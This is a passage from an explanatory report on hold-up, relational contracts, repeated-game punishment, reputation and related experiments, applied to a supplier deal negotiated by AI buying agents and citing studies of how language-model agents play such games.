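Baker and colleagues assume that after one party breaks a promise, the injured party refuses any new informal agreement with it. In their model of two independent firms, the firms can still trade, but they bargain over the price each period and split the gains equally. By the same rule, the supplier and buyer would settle at $10.25, halfway between the $8.50 that other customers pay and the $12 that the other source charges. The supplier would earn $3,250 a month, more than it earned by keeping its promise.

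So the buyer needs an alternative that it would actually use. If it found a second source at $11, leaving would be worth $3,000 a month, compared with $2,500 for staying, and the supplier would have good reason to believe a threat to leave. The buyer would do better to find that source in month two, before the supplier has demanded anything.

### Hold-up, solved backwards

The supplier in this example makes a standard product and can sell it to others. Many suppliers must first pay for something that only one customer can use, such as a mould for that customer's part. They can choose among customers before signing, but once they have paid for the mould, they have only one. Williamson called this shift the "fundamental transformation".

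Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that once one party has made an investment that depends on the deal, the other can take much of the return by demanding new terms, and that firms sometimes merge to prevent this. In their best-known example, they believed that Fisher Body, which supplied car bodies to General Motors, exploited a jump in demand around 1920, and that General Motors bought it in 1926 as a result. The economist Ronald Coase sharply disputed this history. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) built a theory of ownership from the general point. If talks fail, a buyer can take the mould for its parts to another factory only if it owns the mould. Ownership therefore affects both the bargain and how much each side is willing to invest beforehand.

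*Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) uses a game to show how contract terms can help. A seller can adapt a unit to one buyer's needs at a cost of 8 euros. This raises the unit's value to the buyer from 10 to 22 euros, so the two sides together gain 4 euros. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer sees whether the seller adapted the unit, but no court could verify it, so the parties cannot make the price depend on it.

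In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out the solution under each of four arrangements. They start from the last move, work out what a party that cares only about its own money would do there, and then go back one step at a time. The contract price, where there is one, is 15.

- With no contract, the buyer names a price after seeing the unit, and the seller accepts or refuses. The seller has already spent the 8 and has no other customer, so it would take 1 rather than nothing. The buyer offers 1 or less whether or not the seller adapted the unit. Adapting would leave the seller with at best 1 − 8 = −7, so it does not adapt.
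- With a fixed price, the sale goes through automatically at 15. The seller receives 15 either way and saves 8 by doing nothing. The buyer would then pay 15 for a unit worth 10, so it refuses to sign.
- With an option, the buyer may buy at 15 once it has seen the unit, and otherwise there can be no sale at all. An adapted unit gives the buyer 22 − 15 = 7, so it buys. An unadapted one would give it 10 − 15 = −5, so it does not. The seller therefore adapts and earns 15 − 8 = 7.
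- With a renegotiable option, the buyer may buy at 15, or let the option lapse and offer a price of its own. Buying an adapted unit at 15 still gives it 7, but offering 1 gives it 21. The seller would accept the 1, since refusing would leave it at −8 instead of −7. It foresees this and does not adapt.

The last two arrangements differ only in whether the buyer may make a second offer. Making one breaks no promise, because an option never obliges anyone to buy, and the seller accepts the new price voluntarily. The rules on breach that protected a buyer from a supplier's demand for $11.50 would therefore give this seller very little protection. The first option worked because the buyer risked losing the unit altogether, and that risk disappears once the buyer can get it for less.

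In the laboratory, people adapted far more often under the renegotiable option than this reasoning predicts, but the AI agents that Yao and colleagues tested never adapted.

The seller would be safe if it could commit to refusing anything below 15. The law makes this difficult, because two parties who both want a new contract can generally sign one. Limiting the agent's mandate might work better. If the seller's principal has forbidden its agent to accept less than 15, and the buyer believes nobody will lift the limit, the buyer does best to pay 15 and keep its gain of 7. But once the buyer offers 1, the principal would gain by lifting the limit, so the limit works only if the buyer believes the principal is stubborn or out of reach.

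According to Yao and colleagues, the option price must also be higher than both the cost of adapting the unit and the value of the unadapted unit, but lower than the value of the adapted unit. Here that means a price between 10 and 22. At a price of 9, the buyer would take even an unadapted unit, so the seller would have no reason to adapt it.

Economists disagree about how far contracts can solve hold-up, and much depends on whose payoff the investment raises. If a supplier buys a machine that lowers its own costs, an option or ordinary damages for breach can protect the investment even when the parties may renegotiate. Adapting to the buyer's needs is harder to protect because the buyer gets the benefit. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch showed in 1999 that, for such investments, a contract open to renegotiation may do no better than no contract.

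Repeated dealings can help where the contract fails. Suppose the buyer will want another adapted unit each year, and the seller will never again deal with a buyer that lets the option lapse. By paying 1 instead of 15, the buyer gains 14 once but then loses 7 every year, so it pays the 15 if its yearly δ is at least 14/(14 + 7), or two-thirds. But if the seller kept selling it unadapted units at 1, the buyer would make 9 a year, more than the 7 it makes by paying 15, so future trade would give it no reason to pay 15.

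### Contracts as reference points

In this theory, a contract matters only for what the parties can insist on. According to Bartling and Schmidt, economists have traditionally held that a contract changes behaviour because it determines what each party gets if a later renegotiation fails. Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008 that the terms, agreed when both parties still have alternatives, also become their standard for what each of them deserves.

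Hart and Moore assume that each party compares what it gets with the best outcome the contract allows. A party that gets less feels aggrieved and responds by "shading", or performing grudgingly within the letter of the contract. A supplier might ship at the last permitted hour, leave emails until Friday and send its least experienced technician. A court could not identify any of this as a breach. In the model, shading reduces the other side's payoff by a fraction θ, between 0 and 1, of the shortfall that caused the grievance.

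This makes flexible terms expensive. Suppose the supplier and the buyer agree on a price "between $10 and $11.50, depending on conditions". The supplier hopes for $11.50 and the buyer for $10. Whatever price p they settle on, the supplier falls short by 11.50 − p and the buyer by p − 10, which add up to $1.50 a unit. If θ is 0.4, shading costs the two of them a combined 0.4 × $1.50 × 1,000 = $600 a month.

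A fixed price of $10 avoids this loss, since neither side can hope for anything else. But if the cost of a unit rises to $10.50 and the supplier stops, the two firms together lose $1,500 a month, which is the $3,500 they would have gained by trading at $11.50 less the $2,000 the buyer makes elsewhere. Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, describe this as a trade-off between adapting to events and preventing fights over how to divide the gains. They reran an experiment on the theory and also found that contracts acted as reference points, but the shading differed substantially from that in the original.

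The theory gives a buyer's agent a reason to consider how a change comes about. If the agent uses a strong position to force the price from $10 to $9, the supplier may comply but recover some of the difference in ways that delivery records don't show. It is less clear whether this happens when both sides use software, because a profit-maximising program doesn't act out of resentment, though the people who usually still pack the boxes and answer the phone might.

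Drawing on these ideas, David Frydlinger, Hart and Kate Vitasek recommended a "formal relational contract" in a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article. This is a signed contract that also sets out shared goals, guiding principles and a procedure for keeping the two sides' expectations aligned as things change. The principles include honesty, loyalty (giving the other party's interests about as much weight as one's own) and equity (sharing risks and rewards in proportion). An agent can therefore read some of Macneil's norms in the contract itself.

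Under such a contract, a supplier whose costs had jumped would be expected to show its figures, and the buyer could not refuse a change just by citing the agreed $10 price. They might still disagree about what equity requires. If they split the $3.50 cost increase equally, the price becomes $11.75. If they split the gain from the deal equally, the price is $11.25, halfway between the supplier's cost of $10.50 and the buyer's alternative at $12. A contract meant for an agent should specify which split the parties intend, ideally with a worked example.

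The proposal also relies on most people tending to tell the truth and treat others fairly, even when they could gain by not doing so. That assumption is reasonable for two firms whose managers meet every quarter, but less safe when the counterparty is a program instructed only to maximise profit.

### Too many equilibria, too much information

The self-enforcement condition shows which agreements can last, but not which one to choose. If both sides are patient enough, and each would actually leave if the other departed from the agreed price, almost any price between $8.50 and $12 can hold, including a permanent $11.50. The theory therefore does not settle whether the buyer's agent should treat the month-four demand as a breach to punish or as a proposal to move to another stable price. Permanent exit is also not the only punishment that can support an agreement, and a limited one may be enough.

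The standard models also assume a lot about what the parties know. The framework in Watson's *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* covers relationships that have no final period, take place in an unchanging environment and begin with no private information. The supply deal, however, lasts a year, its costs can change, and only the supplier knows what a unit costs to make. Halac (2012) relaxes one of these assumptions by giving the parties incomplete information about how much the relationship is worth. A party can credibly promise only as much as the relationship is worth to it, so a buyer that does not know the supplier's other offers cannot tell which of the supplier's promises are credible.

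In the simplest models, each side also sees a breach at once. Suppose that each month the supplier ships 940 units, charges for 1,000 and sells the other 60 elsewhere at $8.50 each, gaining $510. If the buyer notices the first short delivery and leaves, a δ of about 0.25 is enough to deter the supplier from cheating. If the buyer takes six months to notice, δ has to be about 0.8. An agent that counts every delivery therefore does more to sustain the deal than one that only sends strongly worded complaints twice a year.

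Hidden costs are harder to deal with than hidden shortfalls. If the buyer accepts $11.50, it gains $2,500 a month whatever the supplier's true costs are. If it flatly refuses, a bluffing supplier that believes the refusal goes back to $10, and the buyer gains $4,000. A supplier in real difficulty stops shipping, and the buyer gains $2,000 from its other source. When the two cases are equally likely, refusing is worth $3,000 a month on average, and it is better than accepting unless the chance of real hardship is above 75%. With the same equal odds, asking for reliable proof and paying more only if the supplier provides it is worth $3,250.

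## Punishment, forgiveness and reputation in repeated games

A buyer that leaves for good after month four gives up $2,000 a month compared with the original deal. A shorter absence would cost less and might deter the supplier just as well. Game theorists study this trade-off in repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can base each move on what happened before.

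### Four rules for answering a defection

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, give each player 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other loses 1. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. When the rounds repeat, a player can make its cooperation depend on the other's behaviour:

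- Permanent punishment, or "grim trigger": cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's last move.
- Generous tit-for-tat: do the same, but overlook each defection with a fixed probability, such as one in three.
- Punishment of fixed length: after a defection, defect for a set number of rounds, then cooperate again.

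The conditional complier in Sajja and Zimmermann's simulation uses permanent punishment. They prove that such a rule can sustain a contract between patient parties, but they assume that the parties expect to deal with each other indefinitely and that every violation is certain to be detected.

The folk theorem is the best-known result about such games. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. This is why almost any price between $8.50 and $12 can hold in the supply deal, as can alternating prices, such as $10 in odd months and $11.50 in even ones. The two sides could also get stuck with no trade, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that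 it is likely.

### How long the buyer should stay away

The supplier whose units cost $7 gains $1,500 by charging $11.50 in month four. If the buyer then leaves for T months and returns at $10, the supplier earns $1,500 less in each of those months. The price rise doesn't pay if

1,500 × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ 1,500, which is the same as δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.9, a one-month absence costs the supplier 0.9 times what it gained, which is too little to deter it. Two months cost it 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 times the gain, which is enough.

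| Length of the buyer's absence | Lowest δ that deters the supplier |
|---|---|
| 1 month | none below 1 |
| 2 months | 0.62 |
| 3 months | 0.54 |
| 4 months | 0.52 |
| For ever | 0.50 |

After the third month, a longer absence adds very little. The right length also depends on the supplier's outside option. If its other customers pay $9.50 instead of $8.50, it loses only $500 each month the buyer is away, and at δ = 0.9 the buyer must stay away for four months.

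The punishment also costs the buyer money. It gains $2,000 a month from its other source instead of $4,000, so a two-month absence costs it $4,000, more than the $1,500 it lost in month four. The absence makes sense only if the buyer would otherwise keep paying $11.50. Compared with paying that price, the buyer loses $500 in each month away and gains $1,500 in each month after it returns.

A punishment also needs time to work. If the supplier waits until month 11 to raise the price, only one month of the deal remains, and at δ = 0.9 one month is too short. Sajja and Zimmermann reach the same conclusion about late breaches, since by then the injured party has few payments or deliveries left to withhold. They also point to another deterrent, since a party that could foresee a breach might refuse to sign. It might foresee one from the other side's record or, if both sides are AI agents, by simulating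 its behavior. But this only deters breaches large enough to leave the victim worse off than with no deal, so a buyer that expected to pay $11.50 in months 11 and 12 would still sign.

### Threats that hurt both sides

The totals below are for several possible outcomes over the remaining eight months if the supplier raises the price and the buyer pays it in month four. They ignore discounting and any further price rise near the end.

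| From month five | Buyer's gain, months 5–12 | Supplier's gain, months 5–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps paying $11.50 | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| Buyer leaves for good | $16,000 | $12,000 |
| Buyer leaves for two months, then pays $10 | $28,000 | $21,000 |
| They go back to $10 at once | $32,000 | $24,000 |
| Buyer pays $9 for two months, then $10 | $34,000 | $22,000 |

Once the buyer has left, both sides would do better to go back to $10 immediately. The supplier can propose this, and the buyer's agent has good reason to agree when it compares $32,000 with $28,000. But a supplier that expects the buyer to agree also expects to keep the $1,500 from month four, so the threat of a two-month absence no longer deters it.

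Farrell and Maskin doubt that players who can talk after a breach would carry out a punishment that hurts them both. They think it is inconsistent to claim that the threat of ending cooperation sustains it when both sides know they could simply resume after a breach. A review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) describes another oddity in the usual proof of the folk theorem. The injured player punishes the offender only because the offender would otherwise punish it for being lenient. For example, a supplier that broke the terms would have to punish the buyer for coming back too soon, which is hard to imagine.

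This problem could be worse for language-model agents than for people if the agents are quick to accept an apology that comes with a reasonable offer.

Farrell and Maskin's remedy is to choose a punishment that benefits the victim. They call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a point where both sides would rather switch to another part of the same plan. For patient players, an outcome meets this standard if there is a way to punish each player that satisfies two conditions:

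- the offender gets less than it would have got by keeping to the agreement, even if it makes the best of the punishment;
- the other player gets at least as much as before.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the offender can be punished by having to cooperate for a few rounds while the victim defects. The offender loses 1 point in each of those rounds and the victim gets 3, so the victim has no reason to end the punishment early. This way, patient players can still sustain everything the folk theorem allows. Other games are less favourable. Two firms that compete on price for the same customers, for example, can sustain a full cartel only if each gets at least nearly a third of the profits. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof, repaired it, and showed that their sufficient conditions were correct.

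In the supply deal, the equivalent is the last row of the table, where the buyer offers to continue only if the supplier charges $9 for two months. At δ = 0.9 this costs the supplier $1,710 in present value, which is more than the $1,500 it gained. The buyer earns $5,000 in each of those months, so it won't want to waive this penalty. The supplier will accept, because even at $9 it earns $500 a month more than it could elsewhere.

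A credit on the next invoice would be simpler, but it would have to be about $1,670, because at δ = 0.9 a supplier that refunds $1,500 a month later comes out ahead. The buyer also needs to have its other source ready before it demands any of this. If the buyer can't do without next month's delivery, the supplier can respond by charging $11.50 again.

### Bluffs, hardship and honest accidents

All of this assumes that the supplier raised the price because it could. If p is the chance that its costs have risen to $10.50, answering "$10 or nothing" is worth $4,000 × (1 − p) + $2,000 × p a month to the buyer, or $4,000 − $2,000p. Accepting is worth $2,500, so refusing is better when p is below 0.75. Paying more only on reliable proof of the supplier's costs is worth $4,000 − $1,500p.

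| Chance of real hardship (p) | Refuse | Accept | Pay more only on proof | What proof adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $3,500 | $2,500 | $3,625 | $125 |
| 0.50 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $3,250 | $250 |
| 0.75 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,875 | $375 |
| 0.90 | $2,200 | $2,500 | $2,650 | $150 |

Proof is most useful when the buyer would otherwise struggle to choose between accepting and refusing, but much less useful if the supplier can fake it. When p is 0.5 and more than a third of bluffing suppliers can produce a convincing false invoice, asking for proof does worse than refusing outright.

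The 0.75 figure also depends on the buyer having only two choices. If the buyer can make a final offer of $10.60, a supplier in hardship should accept, since it would earn 10 cents a unit instead of nothing. A bluffer would accept too. The buyer then gains $3,400 a month in either case, which is better than refusing if p is above 0.3. Estimating p is difficult because the demand itself is weak evidence, since a bluffer loses nothing by asking. The agent would have to look at outside evidence, such as the market price of the supplier's raw materials.

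Silent shortfalls raise a similar problem, since 940 units may arrive because of theft, an accident or cheating. Tit-for-tat works badly when a mistake can look like cheating. If a buyer's agent miscounts a full delivery and pays too little, a supplier's agent using tit-for-tat ships less, the buyer's agent pays less again, and they keep taking turns punishing each other for one counting error. If random errors can turn cooperation into defection and defection into cooperation, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time in the long run, however rare the errors are. These feuds end if each side sometimes overlooks a defection. When each does so one time in three, a single mistake leads to only two retaliations on average.

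Too much forgiveness encourages cheating. A buyer that punishes breaches by staying away for two months can overlook about 40% of them at δ = 0.9, as long as the supplier can't predict which ones. If it overlooks more, the supplier gains on average by raising the price.

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a cartel whose members had agreed to limit their output. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean weak demand or cheating. The firms answer any price below a set trigger with a price war of fixed length, then go back to cooperating. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war follows from weak demand. The firms all know this, but they fight anyway because cheating would be profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

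A buyer's agent could easily decide against such a punishment. It might conclude, correctly, that the supplier has no reason to cheat, and so excuse each shortfall as an accident. Once the supplier notices that shortfalls go unpunished, it has a reason to cheat. But if one honest delivery in ten falls below the trigger and the buyer leaves for a month each time, punishing these accidents costs it about $180 a month on average. The buyer can reduce this cost by setting a lower trigger, but the supplier can then get away with larger shortfalls.

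A buyer can respond to short deliveries more cheaply by deducting the price of the missing units from the payment. If the supplier withholds 60 units, it loses $600 and gets $510 by selling them elsewhere, so it is $90 worse off than if it had shipped everything. The deduction removes the gain from cheating even if the two sides never trade again, and an honest supplier that falls short by accident loses only the price of the missing units.

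### Building a name for refusing

A firm's agent may deal with hundreds of suppliers, and its answer to one can affect what the others try. The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated this problem with the chain-store paradox. A chain faces a series of rivals, each deciding whether to open a shop in one of its towns. The chain could start a price war against the first few to scare off the rest. But a price war in the last town would scare off nobody, so the chain would not fight there. The same backward reasoning that undermines a deal with a known end date then rules out a fight in any earlier town.

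*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) solves the puzzle by supposing that the rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early entrants, because the rivals treat a single concession as proof that it is ordinary. In one example, the initial chance is one in ten, and a rival gains as much from an unopposed entry as it loses from a price war. With 100 rivals, the first 97 would stay out. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) likewise finds that fighting early entrants can be rational even when each fight loses money.

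Refusing a supplier that won't back down costs the buyer $500 a month. If giving in led another, similar supplier to demand $11.50 and get it, the buyer would lose a further $1,500 a month. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if giving in has more than a one-in-three chance of prompting one such demand. This reasoning could make an agent too harsh towards a supplier in real hardship. Paying more only on proof of cost partly avoids this, because a bluffing supplier that hears about the concession learns that it would need evidence.

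The strategy becomes dangerous when both sides have a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, both do, and each fights to make the other give in first, even when both are almost certain to lose money in the short run. A large supplier's agent that never accepts less and a large buyer's agent that never pays more could end up in the same kind of fight.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a more general result. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once but see all earlier play. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is a type that always plays the strategy it would most like to commit to. If that player is patient enough, it gets nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could commit. Manea, in *Reputation*, presents this as overturning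 the folk theorem for such games, because the equilibria with low payoffs for the patient player disappear.

The result favours a large buyer that makes one-off purchases from many small sellers, provided that the sellers can see its record, but deals between firms are often confidential. The result is also weaker when players move in turn, because different strategies can produce the same record. Until a supplier asks for a price rise, a buyer that would refuse any rise has the same record as one that would accept. The result doesn't settle the original example, where the supplier and the buyer both expect to trade for a year.

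### Strangers and cheap new names

When traders rarely meet twice, someone other than the victim has to punish cheating. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that patient members of a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with their behaviour. A buyer then needs to see only the seller's label, not the details of each earlier deal.

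Cooperation is possible even without labels. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe how it works in the models of Kandori and Glenn Ellison, where players know only what happened in their own games. A player who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, and its partners do the same, until the defection spreads back to and harms the player who started it.

This kind of contagion is hard to calibrate. If the collapse would be bad enough, a player who has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread, but a collapse that is too mild won't deter cheating in the first place. Lecture slides from Northwestern University (2023) explain Ellison's solution, which is to moderate the punishment so that players have reason both to cooperate and to punish. This works if players are patient enough. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* adapts contagion to allow for accidents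 by having players punish a failure only some of the time. Even so, a firm could hardly use this strategy, because after one supplier cheated it, the firm would have to cheat its honest suppliers.

Labels work better, but only if players can't discard them. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study an online community whose members can drop a bad record by taking a new name. In their model, strangers play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, and some leave each round while newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, members can defect against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If a new name costs nothing, someone who misbehaved can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

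The community can respond by treating all newcomers badly for a while, so that members lose something by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". They mention traders of game cards who expected anyone without a record to send their card first. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, and if a tenth of the members leave each round, the community loses about 5% of the gains from full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium does much better.

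An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to stop a rich cheat might keep out poor but honest traders. Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that gives each person one certified name per community, using cryptography so that the intermediary doesn't learn which name belongs to whom.

A firm can open a new account for an AI agent even more easily than a person can open their own. A buyer's agent should therefore attach a supplier's record to the registered company, or to whoever receives the money, and treat a counterparty with no record as a possible past cheater. The agent could start with small orders and pay only after delivery, or ask for a deposit. At δ = 0.9, it would take an entry cost of about $1,670 to deter a supplier that could gain $1,500 by cheating and return under a new name a month later. Platforms can also compute trust scores for agents, but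 these don't solve the problem if a firm can reset them by opening a new account.

### Extortion that keeps the victim trading

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a new class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using one can fix the relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. In the usual scoring for this work, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets nothing. An extortioner can ensure that its gain above the mutual-defection score of 1 is always, for example, three times the other player's:

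(extortioner's average − 1) = 3 × (victim's average − 1).

The extortioner does this by choosing its next move at random, with odds that depend only on the last round. One version cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner did, 7/26 after only the victim did, and never after both defected. The victim does best by always cooperating, which gives it an average of about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73. Each improvement in the victim's score raises the extortioner's by three times as much, so a victim that learns which moves raise its own score ends up cooperating fully.

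A supplier could get a similar split by charging $11.50 in three months out of four and $10 in the fourth. At the average price of about $11.13, the buyer gains $875 a month compared with having no deal, and the supplier gains $2,625, exactly three times as much. The buyer is never worse off than if it left, so an agent that judges each month separately against its outside option will never leave. It may also interpret the $10 months as a sign of goodwill.

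The victim has to give up points to resist. If it always defects, both players get 1 point a round, so the victim loses about 0.9 points and the extortioner about 2.7. Tit-for-tat also protects against extortion, because a player using it ends up with almost the same long-run score as its opponent, and the extortioner's formula then holds only if both get 1. The buyer's agent could similarly track the average price and, for example, tell the supplier that it will buy elsewhere whenever the last four months average more than $10.50. The supplier loses three times as much as the buyer if the trade stops, so it has more reason to give in, provided it believes the buyer.

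Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 2013 that extortion does not last in large evolving populations. But it does well between two distinct populations, where it benefits the one that adapts more slowly. Buyers and suppliers are two such groups, so a buyer's agent that quickly adjusts to whatever works best could be easier to extort than one that adjusts slowly.

### What the parties still have to work out

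Theory does not settle whether the demand for $11.50 is a breach or a proposal for a new price, so two patient firms that both know the theory could still interpret the demand differently and act accordingly. Games like this have many equilibria, including some with no trade at all, which Sajja and Zimmermann cite as a reason to define compliance and exploitation directly instead of deriving them from game theory. The written contract gives the parties a natural point to return to, since both can see that it sets the price at $10.

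A punishment also has to be recognisable as one. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a small language model play 250 games of 30 rounds against opponents with fixed rules. As mutual defections built up against a tit-for-tat opponent, the model increasingly mistook it for one that always defects. The model then kept defecting, although it could have restored cooperation by cooperating again. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model ended up misidentifying its opponent. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer.

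The model had only 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. It was also given only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection no player could tell from the moves alone which of the two opponents it faced. The opponent had no way to explain its moves, whereas a buyer's agent can write, for instance, "You charged $11.50 against an agreed $10. We will buy elsewhere in months five and six, and order again at $10 from month seven."

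## Experiments and field studies with people and firms

In theory, the buyer's threat to leave over $11.50 is weak because leaving would cost the buyer $500 a month, but an angry purchasing manager might leave anyway. Researchers have measured such reactions in laboratories and real markets, and some ordinary contract terms seem to work only because people react this way.

### Investing without protection

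In the hold-up game from *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?*, a seller decides whether to spend 8 euros adapting a unit for a buyer who may then offer almost nothing for it. Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz ran several versions of the game with a total of 960 participants. Each pair played only once, so nobody could build trust or take revenge later. Yao and colleagues list the number of pairs in which the seller adapted the unit:

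| Arrangement | Does theory predict adaptation? | Pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option to buy at 15 | Yes | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | No | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

The totals include pairs in which someone refused to take part or sign, as a buyer offered the fixed price should in theory. The renegotiable option raised adaptation by about 26 percentage points compared with no contract. Because there were so few pairs, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 43 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

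A general taste for sharing doesn't explain this increase, because a buyer who likes to share can pay a fair price with or without the option. In both cases, the buyer can name a price after the seller has adapted the unit. Hoppe and Schmitz think that sellers came to feel they deserved the option price of 15. Buyers may then have avoided offering less because they expected many sellers to refuse a lower offer, even at a loss to themselves.

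Paying 15 for an adapted unit can be the buyer's better choice even if it isn't certain that the seller would refuse less. Offering 1 would raise the buyer's gain from 7 to 21 if the seller accepted, but the buyer would gain nothing if the seller refused, so paying 15 is better when the chance of refusal is above two-thirds. For an offer of 8, which just covers the seller's cost and would gain the buyer 14 if accepted, the threshold is one-half. For an offer of 12, it is 30%.

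A seller that always prefers 1 to nothing gives the buyer no such reason to hold back. That may be why the renegotiable option helped people but not Yao and colleagues' AI agents.

### Wholesalers who would not give a discount

In *Contracting when enforcement is weak* (2024), Iyer and Schoar tested how real firms respond to a demand for new terms. They hired local business owners in Chennai, India, to pose as customers and buy pens in bulk from 107 wholesalers. About half of the 494 orders were for plain pens, and the rest were for pens printed with a client's logo, which nobody else would want. An order came to about 5% of a wholesaler's weekly revenue, and neither side could realistically go to court over it.

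The researchers then placed one more order with each of 75 of these wholesalers. On the day of delivery, after any printing was done, the customer telephoned to say that the client had cancelled. The customer offered to take the pens anyway for 30% off, then 20%, 10% and finally 5%. (An hour later, the customer called back and agreed to pay the original price.)

As hold-up theory predicts, wholesalers were more willing to give discounts on printed pens, and they often agreed to a price below their own costs. But for 40% of the printed-pen orders (about 14 of only 35), the wholesaler refused to renegotiate or abruptly ended the talks, even though the pens were practically worthless to anyone else.

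Iyer and Schoar suggest that these wholesalers refused because they didn't want other customers to think they were weak. Wounded pride could lead to the same refusals, and the experiment can't separate the two motives. The difference matters for AI agents because an agent that only maximises profit wouldn't refuse out of pride, but a firm can tell its agent to protect the firm's reputation.

Some wholesalers asked to speak to the client or to see evidence of the cancellation. A buyer's agent does much the same when it asks for a supplier's cost invoices.

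The wholesalers also protected themselves by asking for deposits, which averaged 36% of the price for printed pens and 12% for plain ones. The deposits on printed pens covered only about 40% of the production cost, so a wholesaler whose customer backed out would still lose money. Iyer and Schoar conclude that the deposits mainly screen customers, since someone who expects to back out doesn't want to pay one. Wholesalers who asked for larger deposits also gave smaller discounts. An AI agent could use deposits just as well, because they don't depend on anyone's feelings.

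Iyer and Schoar (2015), in *Ex Post (In) Efficient Negotiation and Breakdown of Trade*, report that many renegotiations that would have created value never took place because people feared seeming to extract a better deal. A supplier with rising costs might similarly fall behind on deliveries rather than ask to change the terms. A buyer's agent could make it easier to ask by stating at the start which cost changes it will discuss and what evidence it needs.

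### Price cuts and poor work

People can express resentment by refusing to trade or by working badly. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tested Hart and Moore's theory that people judge an outcome against what their contract allowed. In the experiment, 328 students in Zurich traded for 15 rounds, in new groups each round. In the main version, a buyer chose either a fixed price or a price range, and two sellers competed for the contract. The winning seller's cost then turned out to be either low (20 points, with a probability of 80%) or high (80 points). A fixed price was always too low to allow trade at the high cost.

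Finally, the seller chose the quality. Poor quality cost the seller 5 points more than normal quality and made the goods worth 40 points less to the buyer. A seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

When costs were low, sellers with a fixed price delivered normal quality 94% of the time, at an average price of 40.7. Sellers with a price range did so only 75% of the time, although buyers paid them more (51.1 on average). Under a price range, buyers had to pay at least 75 to get the quality they got for about 40 under a fixed price. Over all rounds, buyers earned 77.9 points with a fixed price and 68.9 with a range, even though they could not trade under a fixed price when costs were high.

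Of the 68 sellers in this version, 27 never delivered poor quality and 24 did so only under price ranges. In another version, where a random draw rather than an auction set the terms, sellers often delivered poor quality under fixed prices too. Sellers seem to have accepted a low price because competition had produced it, so they might be less accepting of a price that a large buyer's agent imposed.

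*How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2015) reports a later experiment by the same economists that is closer to the month-four demand, but with the roles reversed. Some buyers could replace the contract after learning the seller's cost. The seller had to deliver as long as the new price covered the cost, but could still choose poor quality. The study had 692 participants across all its versions.

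| What the buyer did | How often | Poor quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a fixed price when costs were low | 4% | 52% |
| Went below an agreed price range when costs were low | 6% | 55% |
| Raised a fixed price when costs were high | 80% | 15% |

Across all fixed-price deals with low costs, sellers delivered poor quality only 6% of the time. A price cut therefore made poor quality about 46 percentage points more likely, which cost the buyer an average of 18 points. The average fixed price was below 39 and the minimum was 35, so a typical buyer could save only 3 or 4 points by cutting the price. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that this temptation was small, so the low number of price cuts is weak evidence that people would resist a more profitable one.

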